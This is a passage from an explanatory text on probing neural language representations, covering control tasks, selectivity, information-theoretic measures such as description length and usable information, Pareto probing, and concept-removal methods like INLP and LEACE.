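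The 3.2-point difference in the table is not a reliable measure of what the network learned about parts of speech in training, because the two probes may have reached their scores in different ways. One may have memorised word combinations while the other read something closer to a part of speech. A probe on a trained network can even score lower than one on an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman trained one of their networks to predict neighbouring sentences. A probe on its upper layer tagged only 44.3 per cent of words correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the same layer of an untrained network, probably because training had made the words themselves harder to identify.

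### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure directly how well a probe can memorise. They kept the network and the text and replaced the labels with random ones, so that only the probe could learn them. For parts of speech, the procedure is:

1. List every distinct word, or word type, in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word type, with each tag as likely as it is in the real data.
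3. Give every occurrence of a word its type's random tag, in the training set and the test set.
4. Train a probe of the same design on the same representations with these labels, and measure its test accuracy.
5. Subtract the result from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

If "dog" is randomly assigned the label "adverb", it has that label in every sentence. Because the labels are random, the probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorise its label. This is possible only for words in the training data. If these make up 95 per cent of the test set and guessing gets 10 per cent of the others right, the highest expected accuracy is 95.5 per cent.

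Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency links. In the real task, the probe predicts the position of the word that each word depends on. Sentences differ in length, so a fixed random position would not always exist. They therefore randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo. The simplest probe for links between words was bilinear, which means it scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of the coordinates of their vectors. The MLPs in the table have one hidden layer, with 1,000 units unless the table gives another number. Dropout here sets a random 40 per cent of numbers to zero during training, and weight decay penalises large weights.

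| Task and probe | Restraint | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | none | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, linear | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Part of speech, linear | weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP | none | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, MLP | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Part of speech, MLP | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
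| Links, bilinear | none | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Links, bilinear | dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Links, bilinear | weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Links, MLP | none | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Links, MLP | dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Links, MLP | weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

For parts of speech, replacing the linear probe with an MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Even the linear probe got 71.2 per cent right on the control task by memorising random labels. It didn't have to learn the whole vocabulary, because a small number of common words make up much of any text.

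Selectivity is not comparable across tasks. The control for links has only three possible rules, whereas the control for parts of speech has 45 possible tags, so the lower selectivity for links may partly reflect an easier control.

### Which restraints reduce memorising

Cutting an MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 points on the control task, which widened the gap between the two. For predicting links between words, a two-layer MLP also had a wider gap with 50 units than with 1,000. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probes researchers commonly use, with hundreds of hidden units, are larger than they need to be.

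Training on fewer sentences also made the part-of-speech probes more selective, which fits Zhang and Bowman's results. A few hundred sentences are enough to learn general patterns, but they leave out many of the words in the test set. For the link probes, using less data lowered accuracy on the real task too much. Weight decay helped with both tasks, but only within a narrow range of strengths that the researcher has to find by trial and error.

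Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity. It raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 but slightly lowered that of the part-of-speech MLPs. Stopping training early had little effect on the part-of-speech probes but somewhat helped the MLPs that predicted links.

Researchers usually choose a restraint on the probe by picking the setting with the best accuracy on held-out data. This doesn't guard against memorising, because words the probe has memorised also help it on that data. Researchers therefore have to run the control task as well.

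### Comparing the layers of ELMo

Earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added an untrained recurrent layer:

| Representation | Linear probe, accuracy | Linear probe, selectivity | MLP, accuracy | MLP, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
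| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Layer 1 has the highest accuracy, but layer 2 has the highest selectivity. With the MLP probe, layer 2 is even slightly less accurate than the untrained layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because probes on layer 1 and the untrained layer can rely more on word identity, which is a strong clue to part of speech and is easier to read from layers closer to the input. Layer 2's lower accuracy therefore may not mean that it has learned nothing about parts of speech.

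The linear probe's score on the control task, which is its accuracy minus its selectivity, is 71.2 per cent for layer 1 and 65.2 per cent for layer 2. Layer 2 has the higher selectivity because words are harder to identify from it, even though the probe did slightly worse on the real task there. This supports the view that accuracy overstates layer 1's advantage, but it doesn't establish that layer 2 represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang leave that question open.

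For dependency links, which layer is more selective depends on the probe. With the MLP, layer 1 was more accurate (92.5 against 89.5 per cent), but layer 2 was more selective (1.4 against −1.0). With the bilinear probe, layer 1 was ahead on both measures, though only narrowly on selectivity (6.7 against 6.2).

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs controls but criticise the control task. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, and the probe needs context to decide which. In the control task, the word always has the same label, so the probe doesn't need context. The best possible solution is a lookup table that stores each training word's label and assigns the most common label to all other words.

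The control therefore detects only one kind of learning by the probe. Suppose a vector encodes the previous word, and the probe learns that the word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective. The probe has learned some grammar itself, but its selectivity would still be high because this grammar doesn't help on the control task, where labels don't depend on context. The control could also miss the memorisation of word combinations that Zhang and Bowman suspected.

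They also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since anyone who learns a language has to memorise words. That is true of speakers and presumably of language models, but a researcher studying ELMo wants to know whether ELMo or the probe did the memorising. A better reply to Hewitt and Liang is that the control task measures only how much a probe can memorise. An MLP that can learn 92.8 per cent of random labels may still memorise little on the real task if the vectors already make parts of speech easy to extract.

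The two papers also disagree about a set of errors. Hewitt and Liang's MLP often mistook singular names such as "Environmental Systems" for plural ones, probably because of the "-s", while the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP combined separate signs of "plural" and "name" into a distinction that ELMo may not represent. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the MLP makes fewer errors overall, so choosing the more selective probe would mislead researchers more often. The difference in accuracy was 0.1 points, which seems too small to settle the disagreement.

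Pimentel and colleagues recommend always choosing the most accurate probe. Their argument depends on how one defines the information in a representation. Their own control keeps the real labels but replaces each word's contextual vector with one that depends only on the word.

Li and colleagues ran into a different problem with their trained prefix, which makes GPT-2 itself name the part of speech. Its poor results on an untrained GPT-2 had suggested that it learns little by itself, but the control task suggested the opposite:

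| Method | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 | Control task, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 74.48% | 19.80 | 7.66% |
| MLP probe | 69.58% | 24.43 | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 48.75% | 40.81 | 35.76% |

The prefix has the lowest selectivity of the three methods. Li and colleagues point out that Hewitt and Liang's reasoning assumes that success on the control task comes only from the probe. If so, replacing the trained GPT-2 with an untrained one should make little difference to control accuracy. But all three methods did much worse on the control task with the untrained model, so control accuracy depends on the representation too.

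This is probably because a random label still depends on the word, and a trained network can make words easier to identify. The prefix benefits most because it can use all of GPT-2's layers to identify the word and connect it with a label. A control score therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. It is most useful for comparing probes on the same representation, but even then it is hard to interpret when one of the "probes" runs through the network.

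### Controls for other tasks

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a word-level control task for part-of-speech tagging and applied it to seven language models and six languages. Selectivity was positive at every layer for all languages except Igbo. It was low in the early layers, rose through the middle layers and fell slightly at the end. As with the difference between ELMo's layers, some of the rise may occur because words are easier to identify near the input.

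Random labels can't be used as a comparison for every task. Aduah and Meyer also trained probes to predict the topic of a news article. Articles don't recur as words do, so a probe could never reuse a random label it had memorised for one of them. Aduah and Meyer instead compared these probes with ones trained on an untrained recurrent network. For names of people and places, which can be several words long, they saw no obvious way to assign random labels, so they reset the weights of each language model to random values.

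A control can also target the shortcut that the probe seems most likely to use. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for language models that reason step by step. They saved the model's representation vector at each word or word piece of its reasoning. Then they asked the same question again, told the model to answer immediately, and replaced one of its vectors with a saved one. They labelled the saved vector "recovering" if the model now gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. For each of 25 tasks, they trained a linear probe to predict this label from the saved vector.

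Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could exploit this by estimating a vector's position in the chain and predicting the success rate at that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas designed two controls to measure how far this would get it:

- The origin control gives all vectors at the same position one random label. If the draw for position 12 is "recovering", the 12th vector of every chain has that label. A probe can learn this only by working out the position.
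- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. If 30 of 100 vectors at position 12 were recovering, 30 still are, but chance decides which. A probe can then learn only how the success rate varies with position.

They measured selectivity as a difference in AUROC, averaged over the 25 tasks:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
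|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The probes detected some information about position, since the origin control is above 0.5. But position explains little of their success on the real labels, because a probe that used only the success rates would score about 0.55. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for every task and both models. It was weakest for Qwen on questions about causes, where the real probe scored 0.524 and selectivity was 0.042.

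Neither control rules out the possibility that the probe only recognises easy questions. Vectors from an easy question may recover the answer more often wherever they come from in the chain, and Lugoloobi and colleagues could predict a model's success from its representation of the question alone. The within-position control shuffles labels between questions, which destroys this pattern, so a probe that only recognised easy questions would still beat that control. A third control could shuffle the labels within each question, which would preserve the question's success rate but remove any link between the labels and particular steps of the reasoning.

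## Information present and information easy to read out

Alain and Bengio print a photograph of a lion both as a picture and as a hex dump, which shows the image's raw data as digits and letters. They point out that the hex dump contains more information, but only someone looking at the picture would recognize the danger in time to escape.

A probe's score depends on both how much information the representation contains about the label and how easily the probe can extract it. Researchers disagree about which of these a probe should measure. Those who want to measure the amount of information have no reason to prefer simple probes, but measuring ease of extraction requires a definition of "easy".

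### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is. If the label *T* has the value *t* with probability *p*(*t*), its entropy in bits is

H(*T*) = −Σₜ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

A yes-or-no label such as "lion" has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. If only 10 per cent of the pictures show a lion, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, because "no lion" is usually the right guess.

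Mutual information measures how much of this uncertainty a representation *R* removes on average:

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

The conditional entropy H(*T* | *R*) is the average uncertainty about *T* that remains once *R* is known. Suppose half the pictures show a lion, and *R* is a yes-or-no signal that is right 90 per cent of the time for both kinds of picture. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

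### The data processing inequality

A network computes the representation *R* from a sentence *S*, so anyone who knows *S* can work out *R*. Let *T* be a syntactic label. We can split the information that *S* and *R* together provide about *T* in two ways:

I(*T*; *S*, *R*) = I(*T*; *S*) + I(*T*; *R* | *S*)

I(*T*; *S*, *R*) = I(*T*; *R*) + I(*T*; *S* | *R*)

The last term in each line is what the second source adds for someone who already has the first. I(*T*; *R* | *S*) is zero, because *R* adds nothing once *S* is known. I(*T*; *S* | *R*) cannot be negative. Therefore

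I(*T*; *R*) ≤ I(*T*; *S*)

The data processing inequality implies that no representation of a sentence can contain more information about its syntax than the sentence itself does. If the sentence can be recovered from the representation, the two contain the same amount of information about the syntax, because I(*T*; *S* | *R*), the information that the sentence *S* adds about the syntax *T* once the representation *R* is known, is zero.

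Pimentel and colleagues assumed in 2020 that BERT gives every sentence and word position its own vector, which makes the amounts of information in the text and in the vectors equal. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a different kind of model, one that reads from left to right, almost certainly gives different texts different vectors at the last token. They also found no two texts with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six models. The proof assumes smooth functions inside the network, and rounding the numbers can break the result.

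The proof also covers networks with random weights. An untrained network of this kind therefore contains as much information about a text's syntax as a trained one, so mutual information cannot measure what training contributed.

### The argument for the best-performing probe

Pimentel and colleagues propose that probing should estimate mutual information. Researchers cannot calculate H(*T* | *R*) directly, but a probe gives an upper limit. Let *q*(*t* | *r*) be the probability that the probe assigns to label *t* given the vector *r*. Its expected loss on new examples, −log₂ *q* for the correct label, equals H(*T* | *R*) plus a penalty for the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. This penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, so

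I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − (the probe's expected loss)

Suppose H(*T*) is 1 bit, a linear probe has a loss of 0.5 bits, and an MLP has a loss of 0.3 bits. The linear probe shows that the representation contains at least 0.5 bits about the label, and the MLP shows that it contains at least 0.7. Both are lower bounds, so the higher one is closer to the true amount. The best probe for estimating mutual information is therefore the one with the lowest loss on new data, however complex the probe is.

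With a perfect probe, though, the answer would be I(*T*; *S*), which is a fact about language, not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call the search for syntax in such representations "nonsensical" under their definition.

### Control functions

They can still ask how much the context of a word contributes. Their control function *c* removes the context from each vector, and the gain is

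G = I(*T*; *R*) − I(*T*; *c*(*R*))

They used two control functions. One returns the word's fastText vector, a static embedding that another model learned from text, partly from the spelling of words. The other returns a "one-hot" embedding, which starts as a random vector for each word and is trained with the probe. For each language and type of vector, they trained 50 MLPs and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

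The table shows results for parts of speech with multilingual BERT in five of their eleven languages. The last three columns give the uncertainty that remained, in bits:

| Language | Entropy of the tags | With BERT | With fastText | With one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
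| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

For part-of-speech tags, BERT had a positive information gain over fastText in only five of the eleven languages. The largest gain, in Korean, was 8.8 per cent of the tags' entropy. For types of dependency links, the gain was positive in every language but was at most 12.2 per cent, in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a word's part of speech depends too little on context to be a good test of contextual representations.

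The negative gains in Finnish and Turkish cannot be true differences in mutual information, because a control function can only lose information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of learning from limited data. The same problem appears when the two controls are compared. Both identify the word, so in principle they contain the same information about its tag, but in Finnish the remaining uncertainty was 0.19 bits with the fastText vectors and 0.80 bits with the other control. The fastText vectors probably make it easier to generalise to words that were rare or absent in the training data.

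Control functions and control tasks may differ less than the dispute between their inventors suggests. Belinkov writes that Zhu and Rudzicz showed in 2020 that the two criteria are almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments.

### Ease of extraction

Defenders of simple probes can reply that they care about how easily information can be extracted, not how much there is. BERT's representations may contain no more syntactic information than the sentence itself but make it easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that future work define ease of extraction properly. They note that counting a probe's layers is not enough, since an MLP with one hidden layer can represent almost any function if the layer is wide enough.

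Defining "easy to read out" as readable by a linear probe is crude, because it excludes a label that requires multiplying two coordinates just as it excludes one that is encrypted. Saphra and Lopez also pointed out in 2019 that networks aren't trained to make linguistic labels linearly separable. More refined measures count the data or weights a probe needs, specify which probes are allowed, or plot accuracy against probe complexity.

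### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as a problem of sending labels. Alice has the representations and their labels, and Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of *p*, an efficient code needs about −log₂ *p* bits to send that label. A label takes 1 bit if its probability is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits if its probability is 0.9.

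They don't share a trained probe at the start, so the cost of learning has to be part of the total. In the *online code*, Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training procedure. They then proceed in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first block of labels at log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible labels.
2. Both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
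3. Alice uses this probe to send the next block, at −log₂ *p* bits per label.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

Bob can train the probe himself, so Alice never has to send its weights. With *n*₁ labels in the first block, the total is

L = *n*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *hᵢ*)

where the sum runs over all later labels and *p* comes from the probe trained on the blocks before.

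Suppose there are four possible tags and 160 words, and a researcher compares probes on two representations, A and B. For simplicity, each probe gives the correct tag the same probability for every word in a block:

| Block | Words | Probability with A | Bits with A | Probability with B | Bits with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.25 | 40.0 | 0.25 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.50 | 20.0 | 0.25 | 40.0 |
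| 3 | 40 | 0.80 | 12.9 | 0.50 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.90 | 12.2 | 0.80 | 25.8 |

The code length is about 85 bits for A and 146 for B. After training on all 160 words, both probes might reach 95 per cent accuracy on a test set, so the representations would look equally good by accuracy alone. The code for B is longer because its probe needed more examples to learn the pattern. Researchers often report the *compression*, which is the length of the labels encoded at log₂ *K* bits each, divided by the code length. Here it is 320/85, or 3.8, for A and 2.2 for B.

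Voita and Titov also tried a *variational code*, in which Alice does send the weights. Its length is the number of bits needed to send the weights plus the number needed to send the labels given those weights. If a weight's exact value matters little, she can send it at low precision, which takes fewer bits. Training minimises the total length, which also removes hidden units that take more bits to send than they save on the labels.

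### Code lengths for real and random labels

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, including the control task, with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
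| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was 75 per cent longer. The probe could memorise the random tag for each word, but only after seeing many examples. The variational code showed the same pattern. On layer 1, it left the probe's hidden layers with 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

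The comparison by code length also depended less on the probe's design than the comparison by accuracy. Across ten designs, accuracy on layer 0 was higher for the random tags in eight, but their code was longer in all ten. The size of the difference still varied with the design. On layer 1, the online code took 87,000 to 96,000 bits for the real tags and 477,000 to 790,000 bits for the random tags.

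A short code can still reflect patterns the probe learned by itself. Layer 0 contains only word vectors without context, yet the probe compressed the real tags to about a thirtieth of their uncompressed length. Layer 1's shorter code, like its higher accuracy, may partly reflect word identity. Researchers who report code lengths therefore still need baselines.

An untrained network is one such baseline. For the types of dependency links, the online code took 74,000 bits with ELMo's first layer (94.0 per cent accuracy), 106,000 with the same layer with random weights (90.3 per cent), and 175,000 with word vectors alone (80.9 per cent). The trained model had a shorter code than the random one in almost every comparison. In one exception, predicting from layer 2 whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random weights, but the online code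 was shorter for the trained ones.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes an army that intercepts the enemy's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because an army with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but an army that can't break the code learns almost nothing from them.

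They therefore define information relative to a family *V* of allowed predictors. Let H_V(*T* | *R*) be the lowest expected loss that predictors in *V* can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, when they receive *R*. Let H_V(*T*) be the same for predictors that ignore *R*. The usable information is

I_V(*R* → *T*) = H_V(*T*) − H_V(*T* | *R*)

*V*-information equals mutual information if *V* contains every possible predictor. If *V* contains only linear probes, it measures how much a linear probe can learn from the representation.

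Processing a representation can increase its usable information, but by the data processing inequality it can't increase its mutual information with the label. In the earlier XOR example, one coordinate is 1 if the subject is plural and another is 1 if the verb is plural. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe for disagreement always gives both answers a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without the representation, so the usable information is zero. A hidden layer can turn the two coordinates into *u*₁ and *u*₂, from which a linear probe can predict disagreement with a loss as close to zero as we like. This raises the usable information to 1 bit, while the mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the hidden layer.

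This gives another way to understand the negative gains in Finnish and Turkish. A particular kind of probe may be able to extract more information about a word's tag from a fastText vector than from BERT's vector, even though the fastText vector can't contain more of that information.

Usable information can also be easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information is small with high probability if the family is simple enough and there is enough data. For typical families, the upper limit on this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of examples.

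Usable information depends on the best predictor in the family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find that predictor. If the probes on A and B in the coding example eventually reached the same lowest loss, A and B would have equal usable information despite their different code lengths. Description length is therefore more informative when labelled data is scarce.

### Pareto probing

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue for judging a representation by both the accuracy and the simplicity of its probes. Seeking only the most accurate probe is the ordinary engineering task of building a good classifier. If simplicity is the only criterion, it favours representations that do little more than identify the word, because a word's identity is usually enough to predict its part of speech.

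One way to compare representations is to train many probes on each and plot the probes' accuracy against their complexity. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the trade-off in one number. A representation has a large hypervolume if even simple probes do well on it.

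The result depends on how the researcher measures complexity. For linear probes, *Pareto Probing* uses either the rank of the weight matrix or its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. These values measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. For MLPs, the paper measures complexity by how accurately a probe of the same design can fit shuffled labels in its training set. Shuffling can give the same word different labels in different places, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task.

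With the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors gave better part-of-speech frontiers than BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The measure itself may explain part of this result. If a representation's coordinates are ten times larger, a probe can make the same predictions with weights ten times smaller, and therefore a nuclear norm ten times smaller. The one-hot vectors are trained together with the probe, so they can grow in this way, and the norm of the probe's weight matrix doesn't include them.

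Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues take the weak showing of BERT as a sign that the task is too easy. They therefore also trained probes to recover whole dependency trees. Their hypervolumes, with complexity measured by shuffled labels, were:

| Representation | English | Basque | Finnish | Turkish | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| fastText | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
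| BERT | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

BERT now had a clear lead in English, Basque and Finnish and a smaller one in Turkish, but it was slightly behind fastText in Marathi. The Marathi result is less reliable because the treebank has only about 3,000 words of training data. The choice of task evidently matters at least as much as the choice of measure.

### What the researcher still has to choose

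All of these measures depend on decisions about the probe:

| Measure | Main choices |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | Which probes to try in search of the lowest loss |
| Online code | Probe design, training procedure, order and size of the blocks |
| Variational code | Probe design, and the prior that sets the cost of each weight |
| Usable information | The family of allowed predictors |
| Pareto hypervolume | The probes to compare, the measure of complexity and its range |

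*Pareto Probing* warns that a researcher using a variational code can always choose a prior that makes her preferred probe look simple. The online code avoids a prior, but, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out, it depends on the learning algorithm and has no explicit penalty for complexity. A large probe that learns quickly can therefore produce a short code. A short code is reasonable evidence that information is easy to read out if "easy" means learnable from few examples, but not if it means readable by a simple function.

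Usable information is measured relative to a family of predictors, so the choice of family depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who wants to know what a linear layer could read should use linear predictors, and someone comparing inputs for a large parser should allow more powerful ones. The dispute over whether probes should be simple largely disappears once researchers state which of these they want to know. A linear probe's failure is then evidence about whether linear predictors can read the information, not about whether the information is present.

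### What recent studies report

Much recent work still reports only accuracy or a similar score. For example, *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) finds that a linear probe on the language model Qwen3.8 27B is 66.7 per cent accurate at choosing among three labels for how strongly a speaker emphasises a word. The paper defines "represented" to mean only that a linear classifier trained on labelled data can recover the information, which is close to saying that the usable information for linear probes is above zero.

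Description length seems to be the most common of the newer measures, perhaps because the online code only requires training an ordinary probe several times. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to study how models represent features of speech sounds, and reports compression to compare languages with datasets of different sizes. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses description length because accuracy depends heavily on a probe's settings. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines it with control tasks to study a time-series model. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) tracks usable information from layer to layer. Pareto curves appear to be rarer.

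Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to interpret ordinary scores. The *floor* is the best score that simple features of the input allow, and the *ceiling* is the best score that the whole input allows, which no representation can beat because of the data processing inequality. Garg then calculates

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one test, small transformers had to combine the results of several studies whose reliability varied. When Garg changed the data, a probe's score for the total precision of the studies fell from 0.64 to 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. The score fell because the new data contained less information about the answer, not because the representation got worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe achieved 78 per cent of the possible improvement from floor to ceiling before the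 change and 82 per cent after it.

Garg also revisited the Othello probes. A baseline that labels each disc by who placed it, ignoring all later flips, correctly classifies 80 per cent of squares as black, white or empty. The linear probe for these labels reached only 74 per cent. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, the baseline scored 81 per cent and the linear probe 99 per cent, so this probe must have read out some information about the flips.

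The calculation is less reliable for ordinary text, where the ceiling is usually unknown. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can only lower the resulting share. The researcher also has to choose which features count as simple, and a richer set could raise the floor.

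## Whether the network uses what a probe finds

Suppose a network judges whether film reviews are favourable, and its middle layer has two coordinates. The first, *a*, measures how positive the wording is. The second, *t*, is 1 if the review is in the past tense and −1 if it is in the present. The later layers copy both numbers forward, and the output layer computes 3*a* + 0*t*. A linear probe can decode the tense perfectly from any layer that contains *t*, but the network doesn't use it, since changing *t* to any other number leaves every judgement the same.

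Real networks can easily contain such leftovers. Skip connections copy a representation forward by default, and removing a harmless coordinate would do little to reduce the training loss. If the next layer only multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* with fewer rows than columns, *h* can also change along some directions without changing *Wh*. A probe can read those directions as well as any others.

Control tasks and description lengths cannot show whether the network uses a property that a probe finds, because they involve only the representation and the probe. A researcher also has to look at the network's output. TCAV does this in a limited way, since its directional derivative measures how the class score responds to a very small step along the concept's direction. Other methods make a property useless for the task during training, or remove or replace it afterwards.

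### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of 393,000. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help a network choose among the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. They repeated the procedure for singular subjects and for singular objects.

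They then froze the networks and trained MLP probes on sentences in which the property did vary. The training and test sentences had different target words, so a probe could not succeed by memorising words. For a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the probes' accuracies were:

| Property | Network trained on mixed pairs | Network trained on pairs where the property never varied |
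|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors the networks started with. Networks that started from random word vectors encoded tense much more weakly, and accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent when they were trained on all the pairs. The main result still held, at 63.8 per cent for mixed pairs and 63.1 for past-tense pairs.

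The sorting was imperfect because the automatic tense labels agreed with those of the probing dataset only 89 per cent of the time. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also used artificial strings of letters. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers randomly inserted a "c" somewhere after the first letter in half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller representations encoded the "c" less well, perhaps because they had less room for it.

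### Projecting a direction out

Removal tests work on networks that have already finished training. If the network uses a property, removing it from the representation should make the output worse. A linear probe with weights *w* suggests a direction to remove:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*

This subtracts the component of *h* along *w*. With *w* = (3, 4) and *h* = (2, 1), the fraction is 10/25 = 0.4, so *h*′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's weighted sum is now 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, as it is for every other input, so this probe can no longer tell inputs apart.

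A new probe may still predict the concept after the first probe's direction is projected out. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the representation is (*s* + *n*, *n*), where *s* is the concept (+1 or −1) and *n* is noise. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers *s* exactly. Projecting out that direction leaves (*n* + *s*/2, *n* + *s*/2), and a new probe that uses the sign of either coordinate is right 69 per cent of the time.

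Ravfogel and colleagues therefore repeat the step in *Null It Out* (2020). Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, projects out its directions, trains another probe on what remains, and continues until new probes do hardly better than guessing. In the example, the second round removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0). Both the concept and the noise are now gone, and the network may have needed the noise for something else.

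The difference of class means is a better choice here. It is (2, 0), and projecting it out leaves (0, *n*), which keeps *n* but has no information about *s*. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the two methods on gender in word vectors. A single mean projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

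Belrose and colleagues went further in *LEACE* (2023), which gives a formula for removing a concept with the smallest possible change. Let **δ** be the difference of class means, **μ** the overall mean and Σ the covariance over all examples. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula comes to

*h*′ = *h* − [(**δ** · Σ⁻¹(*h* − **μ**)) / (**δ** · Σ⁻¹**δ**)] **δ**

LEACE measures the concept with one vector, Σ⁻¹**δ**, and subtracts it along another, **δ**. Haufe and colleagues call the first a filter and the second a pattern. In the example, LEACE turns (*s* + *n*, *n*) into (*n*, *n*), which removes exactly what the concept added.

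After LEACE, both classes have the same mean on the data used to fit it. No linear classifier can then achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the representation, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss. Among all functions of the form *Ah* + *c* that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the representation.

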